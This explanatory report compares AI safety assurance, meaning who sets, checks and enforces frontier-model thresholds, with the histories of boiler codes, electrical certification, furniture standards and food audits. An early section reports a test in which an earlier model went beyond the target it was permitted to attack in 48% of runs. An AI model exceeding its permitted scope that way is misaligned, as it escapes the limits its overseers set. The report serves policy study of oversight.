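# Private standards and public inspection in AI safety assurance

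## Who sets a safety threshold, who checks it and who enforces it

A safety threshold is a stated limit, numerical or descriptive, that separates acceptable products from those that need further testing or safeguards. For example, it can be the highest permitted pressure in a steam boiler or the level of hacking ability at which an AI company must restrict a model. Someone has to set the threshold, someone has to check products against it, and someone has to act when a product crosses it. In some industries manufacturers have done all three, while in others they have shared the work with engineering societies, insurers, private certifiers or state inspectors. Most of this division of labour is still unsettled for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

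### One release decision, five tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Like its main competitors, OpenAI has a safety framework, which states the capability levels that require safeguards and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its framework, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working exploits for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the company's safety tests, also covers outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier AI, and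 Apollo Research, a private evaluator. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model to a limited set of organisations immediately and to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users over the following days.

A release of this kind involves five tasks, and a different party could do each of them. The first is to describe what counts as Critical. The second is to gather evidence by setting the model to work on real software. The third is to judge that evidence, since a person has to decide whether a working browser exploit meets the description. The fourth is to pay for the work; British taxpayers fund UK AISI, while a company pays for its own test team. The fifth is to act on failure by deciding what the rating means for customers. OpenAI wrote the threshold, gathered much of the evidence, judged it and announced the outcome, while the outsiders supplied further evidence.

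One result from the launch shows why the division matters. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in 0% of cases. Astra's score may well be right, but OpenAI also trained the model and published the result, so an outsider who relies on the score has to trust the company at every step.

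In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that frontier AI needs three things, which are standards, incentives to follow them and evidence that companies do follow them. Enforcement in this scheme need not come from the state. Brundage would prefer federal fines in the United States, but he also lists insurance premiums, purchasing rules and investors' checks as ways to enforce a standard. The finer division into five tasks is useful because gathering evidence and judging it can be separate tasks, and because money can bias both. An auditor who depends on the audited firm for next year's contract has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result in the firm's favour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor,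 and new ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the firms they examine.

### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest kind of threshold only decides which products get a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses one to pick out general-purpose models that may pose large-scale risks. It sets the line at 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training, a total known as training compute. A developer can estimate that figure before the model exists, and an outsider can check it. But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms all make models more capable without raising their training compute, and it recommends compute mainly as a first filter.

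In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They showed weaker support for using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this use (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). Those in the private sector may be less supportive because their companies would have to do the extra testing.

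Other thresholds require safeguards once a model has a specified capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, a general-release model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic accepted that this would also divert some legitimate scientific work. It later released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. Because the capability is the same in both, permission to use it depends on the safeguards and the customer. A red line is a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable. Western and Chinese scientists proposed several in 2024, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human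 approval.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply than thresholds based on a count of operations. The experts in the survey agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds difficult to set and evaluate (1.21), and that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13). Two competent testers could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate.

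The third kind of threshold sets the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use such limits, including a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, must set similar limits, but they choose the limits themselves. Under the wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), they must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each large-scale risk they identify and explain how these guide their decisions.

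Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from an industry body of leading AI developers, contrasts aviation, which has a long record and well-understood failures, with AI, which has a short history and is likely to fail in new ways. Some participants in the discussions that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises objected to this kind of argument, saying that nuclear power was also a new industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

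The other part of the difficulty is disagreement about values, which more data would not settle. Suppose everyone agreed that one model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and that another carries a 1 in 10 chance per year of an accident that kills one. The expected toll is the same, a tenth of a death per year. Some people will still think the first model is worse, because a single catastrophe can break a community in a way that scattered accidents do not. Others will want to know who benefits from each model, whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit, and whether anyone asked them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this when it writes that risk thresholds require difficult discussions of "normative tradeoffs".

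Technical methods also require value judgements. A cost-benefit analysis has to put a price on a life, and using another industry's threshold means accepting the judgement its regulators made. Experts in Schuett and colleagues' study gave lukewarm and nearly equal support to expert opinion (0.63), other industries' thresholds (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) as ways of setting the limit. Other kinds of threshold involve the same value judgement, though less visibly. A company that calls a certain hacking ability critical has already decided, at least roughly, how much harm would be too much.

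### From self-declaration to state inspection

A private standard is a technical rule negotiated and published by a non-governmental body, such as an engineering society, a standards committee or a group of companies. It has no legal force of its own, though a statute, contract or insurance policy can give it some. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets a standard, whether the maker, a private body or the state carries it out. Public inspection is the narrower case in which state officials examine a product or firm and can compel access and start enforcement. A government laboratory that tests a model only because the developer invited it has the skills to inspect but lacks these powers. In delegated inspection, private persons do the checking with powers or approval from a public authority.

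These elements combine into arrangements that range from self-declaration to state inspection. Under self-declaration, the maker tests its own product and announces that it meets the threshold. Private certification adds an outside examiner, whom the maker usually chooses and pays, and the certificate's value depends on how much buyers and insurers trust it. In a third arrangement, the government licenses the examiners and can withdraw their licences. American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) take this form, and interface, a European think tank, has argued for a similar system in which the EU's AI Office would accredit and oversee private assessors. Under state inspection, government inspectors examine the product themselves and can stop its sale.

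In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. His model was FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But their plan included no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a supervising agency, the arrangement is much closer to private certification than the one Hassabis proposed.

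Safety checks vary in depth as well as in who carries them out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them; at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. The scope of the check matters too. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, advises that the independence and specificity of an assessment should both fit its purpose. As a cautionary example, it cites a 2021 New York City law that made audits of AI hiring tools compulsory. The scope of those audits appears to have been too narrow to change much in how employers behaved.

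### The case for industry and the case for the state

Those who would leave most of the work to industry argue first that it has the expertise. The people who understand a frontier model best are generally those who built it, and AI companies employ many of the researchers who study how such models fail. The second argument is that industry can adapt faster than government. Hassabis wants testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), and legislatures are seldom dynamic. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors over both self-assessment and sole reliance on government, warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. At that pace, a rule that takes two years to amend would be written for products that no longer exist.

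The case for the state rests on independence, compulsion and public accountability. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring outsiders only partly solves this. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who allow outside assessment mostly do so under individual contracts, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it can be published. An official with a legal right of entry does not have to negotiate these terms. Public accountability matters most for limits on acceptable risk. If such a limit is a value judgement, technical knowledge gives a company no special claim to make it, whereas voters can remove a government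 whose judgement they reject.

Neither case covers every task equally well, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed seem to have recognised this. They rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, by governments alone (−0.42), preferring panels that include both along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). For checking, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). These opinions, given in 2024 by fewer than half of the people invited, suggest that one group may be best at setting a threshold and another at checking it, but they are not evidence that any of these arrangements works.

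California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already splits these roles by relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with private evaluators, though doubts remain about the science of testing and the independence of the field. The scientific doubts apply to public testers too, because it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know (CDT, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026).

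### Questions for comparing industries

Boilers, aircraft, electrical goods, food and medical devices have all had safety thresholds for decades, and some of the arrangements around them failed badly. Five questions make their histories comparable with one another and with AI. Who set the threshold, whether as a number or a description? Who checked products against it, and what access did they have? Who paid the checker, and could the payer switch to another one?

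The fourth question is what happens after a breach, which can lead to a ban, a fine, a lost certificate, a higher insurance premium or nothing at all. Experts in the 2024 survey agreed that companies should disclose a breach publicly (average 0.81). They were split or undecided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (average 0.00), mainly because they did not trust the risk estimates.

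The last question, how the number changed, is easy to overlook because a threshold can be sound when it is written and useless five years later. Private rules can change quickly. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025 were all dated between April and September of that year. This speed lets a company correct a mistake quickly, but it also lets the company change a threshold just as its next model approaches it, so it matters who has to agree to the change.

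## Steam boilers: state inspectors, insurers and an engineers' code

A steam boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel, which explodes when the pressure inside exceeds what the metal can hold. In the nineteenth century, boilers powered riverboats, mills and factories. Governments, engineers and insurers tried several ways to make boilers safe, and the United States ended up with a private technical code that the states made law.

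### Federal inspectors on the steamboats

American boiler explosions first became a political issue on the rivers. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western waters over three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country. Western boats used crude high-pressure engines, and for most of this period the pumps that fed their boilers stopped whenever the boat did. Crews often kept the fire going at a dock to save time, so the water level fell and the heat weakened the exposed metal.

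Congress passed its first safety law after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati in April 1838. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, call the resulting inspection system "rather toothless". Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria for doing so. An inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory, and some were fraudulent.

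In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed act for passenger steamboats. It capped the working pressure of a new high-pressure boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron plate, at 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by its strength compared with this one. Once a year they also had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure.

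The inspectors could now refuse a certificate, order repairs, summon witnesses and revoke an engineer's licence. If a boat failed, no other board could inspect it until the owner had dealt with the objections, so owners could not simply try another board. The Treasury paid the inspectors and could remove those who neglected their duty.

Langlois and colleagues combine records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their annual rates gives these figures:

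| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, before the first law | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–52, under the 1838 law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60, under the 1852 law | 2 | 28 |

The first drop followed the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from that law once they allowed for the existing downward trend. They did find an effect from the 1852 law. They estimate that if the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860, whereas the actual figure was 2.2 in both years. The effect disappeared when they moved the turning point to 1848 or 1850, which supports the view that the law made a difference. But steam-driven pumps that worked while a boat stood still, stronger boiler ends and better water gauges all spread at about the same time,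 and the statistics cannot fully separate their effects from those of the inspections.

The historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that the unregulated system failed and that mounting deaths forced a reluctant government to act. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was becoming safer per mile long before 1852. They suggest that federal research may have helped more than federal inspectors did. That research included experiments in which the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry.

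Their own figures partly support Burke, however. Deaths per billion person-miles rose from about 72 in 1840–44 to about 119 in 1850–52, probably because explosions on larger and fuller boats killed more people. Traffic also grew, so annual deaths on the western rivers rose from roughly 60 to more than 200. National totals are less certain. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia entry, puts deaths at more than 700 in the eight months before the act.

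Disasters continued under the inspectors. In a letter printed in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions*, a reader complained that they had responded to the *Ocean Spray* accident by revoking the engineer's licence. In April 1865, five years after Langlois and colleagues' series ends, three boilers exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died. An 1871 act created the Steamboat Inspection Service and extended the stricter rules to freight boats, ferries and tugs.

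### Insurers as inspectors

Britain regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains but left those in mills and factories to their owners. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, whose inspectors examined members' boilers for an annual subscription of 30 shillings each. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* recounts that Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

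The association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up, so some owners stayed away. Insurance companies saw an opening and began to sell inspection and cover together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but competition forced it to offer a financial guarantee of its own in 1864.

In principle an insurer is a good inspector because it has to pay for its mistakes, but in Britain the payments were often too small for this to work. Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get cheap inspections, and the insurer sometimes decided that such a small risk was not worth a visit. Injured workers and bereaved families seldom won compensation in court, so owners and insurers did not pay for most of the harm that explosions did to people. This gap also matters for proposals to make AI developers carry insurance.

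The private inspectors also had no power to shut down a boiler. Charles Thompson, the chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers his company had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results. Independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in use at the time.

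Britain recorded 104 boiler explosions in the 1840s (209 deaths), 248 in the 1850s (486 deaths) and 483 in the 1860s (710 deaths). These figures do not show that private inspection was useless, because record-keeping improved, the number of boilers grew, and most boilers had no inspector. Inspected boilers had good safety records, although witnesses in 1870 suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were already careful.

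The clearest effect of the private bodies was political. They opposed compulsory inspection, and their lobbying probably helped to stop a bill for it in 1869. The chairman of the select committee that considered the question in 1870 and 1871 also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would take less care if someone else was responsible for safety.

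Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, but it only provided for official inquiries after an explosion. Britain averaged about 43 explosions and 51 deaths a year in 1878–81, and 39 explosions and 31 deaths a year in 1882–85. A single disaster can move averages this small, and deaths had already been falling since about 1870. Bartrip lists stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection, medical care and employers' liability among the possible reasons for the decline, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

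In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting and insuring boilers in 1866. It wrote its own boiler standards in 1888, and a manufacturers' association adopted them the following year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

Explosions were still common. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the next decade. Hartford's records show 365 in 1897, or one a day. These totals are a poor measure of the quality of Hartford's inspections, because the country had many more boilers by then and owners were running them harder. A typical pressure rating rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

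### Two explosions in Massachusetts

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. The state then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts now had its own thresholds, such as a limit of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers.

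Public rules and a public inspector did not prevent another disaster two years later. The Morewood Lake Ice Company in Pittsfield owned a second-hand locomotive boiler that it used two or three weeks a year. A state inspector examined it in the spring of 1910 and, after some alterations, approved it for 70 psi.

Rust had clogged the fittings of the boiler's pressure gauge, so it read too low. On 29 December, the first day of the ice harvest, the safety valve opened when the gauge showed only 35 to 40 psi. The valve was set to open at 80 psi, so the engineer thought it was faulty and removed its cap. The pressure kept rising until the boiler exploded, killing 17 people and injuring 20.

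A limit of 70 psi may have been safe for that boiler, but the inspector had seen it once, months earlier. Staying within the limit on the day depended on a working gauge, a working valve and an engineer who could tell which was right if they disagreed. The valve was set above the approved pressure. The judge who led the inquest found that no living person had caused the deaths by an unlawful act, and Massachusetts made its rules stricter.

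### How the pressure limit works

ASME began work on a national code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. At its centre was a formula for the highest pressure at which an owner could run a boiler:

**allowed pressure = (tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)**

Steam pushes the two halves of a cylindrical boiler apart, and the force on the plate grows with the boiler's radius. Thicker or stronger plate resists more force. Tensile strength is the pull, per square inch of metal, at which the plate breaks. Rivet holes weaken the seams, and joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. Radius, plate thickness, tensile strength and joint efficiency together give the pressure at which the boiler should burst. Dividing that pressure by the safety factor gives the pressure the code allows.

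Suppose the steel breaks at 55,000 psi, the plate is 0.375 inches thick, the seam is 70% as strong as the plate and the radius is 30 inches. The bursting pressure is 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.7 ÷ 30, or about 481 psi. A safety factor of 5 gives an allowed pressure of about 96 psi, and a factor of 4 gives about 120 psi.

Engineers can measure every number in this calculation except the safety factor, which has to cover hidden flaws, corrosion, bad gauges and careless operators. They can learn from experience that a factor of 2 is reckless or that 20 is wasteful, but not that 5 is right and 4 is wrong. Someone has to decide whether the extra safety is worth its considerable cost. With a factor of 4, the boiler in the example could run at 96 psi with plate 0.3 inches thick, which would save a fifth of the steel in its shell.

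Manufacturers can raise the limit under the formula by making the seam stronger. Improving it from 70% to 90% of the plate's strength raises the allowed pressure to about 124 psi, with the factor still at 5. Engineers of the period argued fiercely over such calculations, although most of the rival formulas differed more in refinement than in substance, according to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery.

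Congress had made a similar judgement in 1852 without stating a safety factor. Its limit of 110 psi put a stress of 9,240 psi on the plate of the standard boiler. If the iron broke at 50,000 psi and the seams were 70% as strong as the plate, the implied safety factor was about 3.8. The annual hydrostatic test checked only part of this margin, because it went no higher than one and a half times the working pressure. Passengers relied on the quality of the iron for the rest, so the act made manufacturers stamp every plate with their name and the plate's grade.

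### Who negotiated the code

According to ASME, Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a national code. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists the other members as an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. These people knew boilers well, and several had a financial interest in the code. The list includes nobody who represented the people working near the boilers.

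Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules from those for stationary boilers. The angriest critic, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business named John C. Parker, attacked "the propaganda for state control of boiler design" in a 1914 letter and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company and others. His charge is hard to judge because most histories of the code come from its supporters. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one critical history of codes and standards.

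The code required a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, so the opponents of pressure limits lost on the main point. The first edition, from 1914, initially accepted a factor of 4 for existing boilers, so their owners did not have to scrap equipment or cut its pressure as sharply. That edition covered only stationary boilers, which excluded railway locomotives.

Old boilers were only partly exempt. The code bars those with lap seams, in which one plate overlaps the next, from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old. The museum curator John Bowditch explains that cracks in such seams develop slowly, so a boiler can run safely for years before it fails. ASME's committees later reduced the safety factor for new boilers, to 4 in the mid-twentieth century and to 3.5 in 1999, as materials and inspection methods improved.

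### How a private code became law

ASME could not make anyone follow its code. State legislatures made it binding by writing it into law, and by the early 2000s 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted at least parts of it, according to ASME. The text the Wisconsin Legislature publishes even specifies where a manufacturer must stamp certain boilers.

At first the states applied their rules separately, so a manufacturer that sold across the country had to meet each state's rules. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with 22 state stamps on it.

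In 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler approved in one state would be acceptable in another. Its aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, Brennan reports, 338 inspectors held the board's commission, 75 manufacturers could register boilers with it, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

The resulting division of labour is still largely in place. ASME's volunteer committees write the technical rules, and states decide whether to make them compulsory. State inspectors share the checking with insurance company inspectors who hold official commissions, which is a form of delegated inspection. Unlike a British owner in the 1860s, an American owner who keeps a boiler running against an insurer's verdict is breaking the law if the state requires a certificate.

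The number of lives the code has saved is harder to estimate. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it "outstanding" but gives no count of explosions or deaths before and after adoption. The code's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the same decades. Welded drums, X-ray examination of welds and reliable flame controls all arrived in the 1930s, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors. The code probably helped to spread good practice, but the evidence for its effect is weaker than that for the steamboat act of 1852.

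### ASME v. Hydrolevel

The first edition of the code had 114 pages, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000. A code this long raises constant questions about its meaning, which ASME's committees answer. In the 1970s a company used one of these answers to damage a competitor, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

The product at issue was a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a small rival, introduced a version with a short time delay and in 1971 won over an important customer.

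A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code, and the chairman was an executive at Hartford, the boiler insurer. The two men helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME's letterhead and suggested that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

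Hydrolevel complained, and ASME stated in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays. But customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws. McDonnell & Miller and Hartford settled, while ASME fought the case and lost.

The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that ASME was liable, even though it had never approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. Its volunteers had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for the society. The majority reasoned that ASME's reputation gave these volunteers the power to harm a competitor, and that only ASME could stop them from abusing it. If the society were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to look closely at what its volunteers did. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose triple damages, the usual antitrust remedy, on a non-profit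 body for the unauthorised acts of its volunteers.

The majority had the better argument about incentives, because a customer who receives a letter from a standards body cannot see who wrote it or which company employs the writer. ASME began publishing its boiler committee's interpretations in 1978, during the lawsuit, and publication gives competitors a chance to challenge a biased answer. Antitrust law also concerns AI companies that set safety standards together, though the worry there is often about agreements among the companies themselves.

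## Electrical goods and fresh food: when private certification held and when it failed

Fire insurers in the 1890s, like boiler insurers before them, had to pay when their customers' new equipment destroyed a building. So they backed a laboratory that tested electrical goods, and its mark became one of the best-known safety symbols in the world. American food retailers later relied on private certifiers too. In July 2011, one certifier gave a Colorado melon farm a top rating six days before the first person fell ill in a deadly outbreak.

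### The fire insurers' laboratory

In 1893 William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. The fair lit about 160,000 bulbs at night and had no major electrical fire. Merrill then opened a small laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and "modest support" from two regional organisations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He ran his first test in March 1894, and the laboratory incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

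The insurers stayed involved with UL through their national board, which sponsored it. In 1912 the board's president told its annual meeting that UL needed more space and had almost finished a new building (speech reprinted in Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History*).

UL began its label service in 1906. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill had seen how easily firms could sell worthless fire equipment and wanted buyers to be able to recognise the devices that worked. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the mark. On electrical goods, the label means less than some buyers assume. It shows that a product passed safety tests, not that it works well, according to the introduction to a reprint of Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955).

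### Testing the sample, then visiting the factory

A laboratory needs a written standard to test against. A standard for an electric heater might limit how hot the case gets and how much current can leak to a person who touches it. UL writes many of its own standards. Federal rules for workplace equipment allow a private standard if the body that wrote it considered the views of industry, experts, users, consumers and government, according to eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*. They also allow standards with certain national designations.

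The laboratory tests a sample and records how the manufacturer built it, including its critical components and any limits on its use. This record matters because a manufacturer could submit a good sample and then switch to a cheaper part. An inspector therefore visits the factory before the first certified product ships and continues to visit afterward.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, sets minimum requirements for these visits in its *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019). The default is four visits a year, or two if the factory has a good record, and inspectors normally arrive without warning. They compare products with the written description, check the factory's test equipment and make sure quality staff are separate from production staff. At least once every two years, they must physically examine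 a representative sample of each product still in production.

### How the mark became nearly compulsory

No general federal law requires a UL mark on a household lamp, but a manufacturer that skips certification can lose much of its market. Large retailers often refuse to stock uncertified electrical goods, insurers prefer certified equipment, and local electrical inspectors usually accept a product with a recognised mark without testing it themselves.

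In workplaces the pressure to certify comes from the law. OSHA requires certification for many kinds of equipment and generally accepts it only from a laboratory it has recognised. A laboratory that applies for recognition has to prove its competence, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratories pay for OSHA's audits. This lets a small public agency oversee far more factories than it could visit itself.

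OSHA can also withdraw recognition, as it did in 2008 after finding deficiencies in the work of Applied Research Laboratories (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008). A laboratory may change its pass-fail criteria by notifying OSHA, supplying its data and certifying that the new criteria are at least as effective. If OSHA disagrees, it stops recognising that part of the laboratory's work.

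The regulation requires laboratories to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers whose goods they test. Yet manufacturers pay for the tests and can choose between UL and rivals such as SGS and TÜV Rheinland. Since 2019 OSHA has interpreted independence as the ability to identify, eliminate and control risks to impartiality. That is a weaker condition than "completely independent" suggests, and it means OSHA has to rely on its audits to catch any laboratory that competes by being lenient.

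### A voluntary standard that was too weak

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods. Since 1981, the law has required it to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply substantially. The first condition was not met for dressers, which can tip over and crush a child who climbs on the drawers.

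The furniture industry had a voluntary standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. Its 2019 version did not adequately account for carpeted floors, filled drawers or the forces of a climbing child. According to Millar (2022), the CPSC had been working on its own rule since 2017 and approved one in October 2022. In December, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which required the agency to adopt a voluntary standard if one met a list of criteria, and otherwise to write a mandatory standard within a year.

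ASTM published a stronger version of its standard on 1 February 2023. In April the CPSC voted 3–1 to make it compulsory (CPSC, *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units*, 2023) and withdrew the rule it had approved six months earlier. The dissenting commissioner, Richard Trumka Jr., had proposed 11 motions and amendments to defeat or delay the decision (Woodworking Network, *CPSC adopts ASTM tipover rule mandatory federal standard*). In a published statement, he called the decision a "grave error" that would increase children's risk of death.

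ASTM's standard has applied to new dressers since September 2023. As with the boiler code, a private committee wrote the threshold and the state made it binding. The committee did not produce a version the CPSC would accept until a stricter public rule was imminent. But the duty to rely on voluntary standards explains only part of the delay, because writing public rules is also slow, and the CPSC had taken five years to reach that point.

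### The audit at Jensen Farms

Retailers and distributors commonly require fresh-food suppliers to pass an audit by a private company. The supplier usually pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) adds that suppliers want the cheapest certification they can get. Some audits cost as little as $1,000, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent about $8,000 on an inspection, according to figures quoted in *Killer Cantaloupes* (Bailin, 2013), a case study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

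Jensen Farms grew cantaloupes in south-eastern Colorado and sold them through a distributor, Frontera Produce, to Walmart and other chains. Frontera required an audit and made the growers pay for it. The auditing company, Primus Labs, handled about 15,000 audits a year and gave this one to a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety.

In August 2010 Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the farm 95% and a "superior" rating. When the owners asked him how to make their operation safer, he advised them to replace a machine that cooled melons in recirculated water, which could spread contamination. Partly on his advice, they bought second-hand equipment that its previous owner had used for potatoes. They also stopped adding chlorine to the wash water, because the new system used fresh water and did not reuse it.

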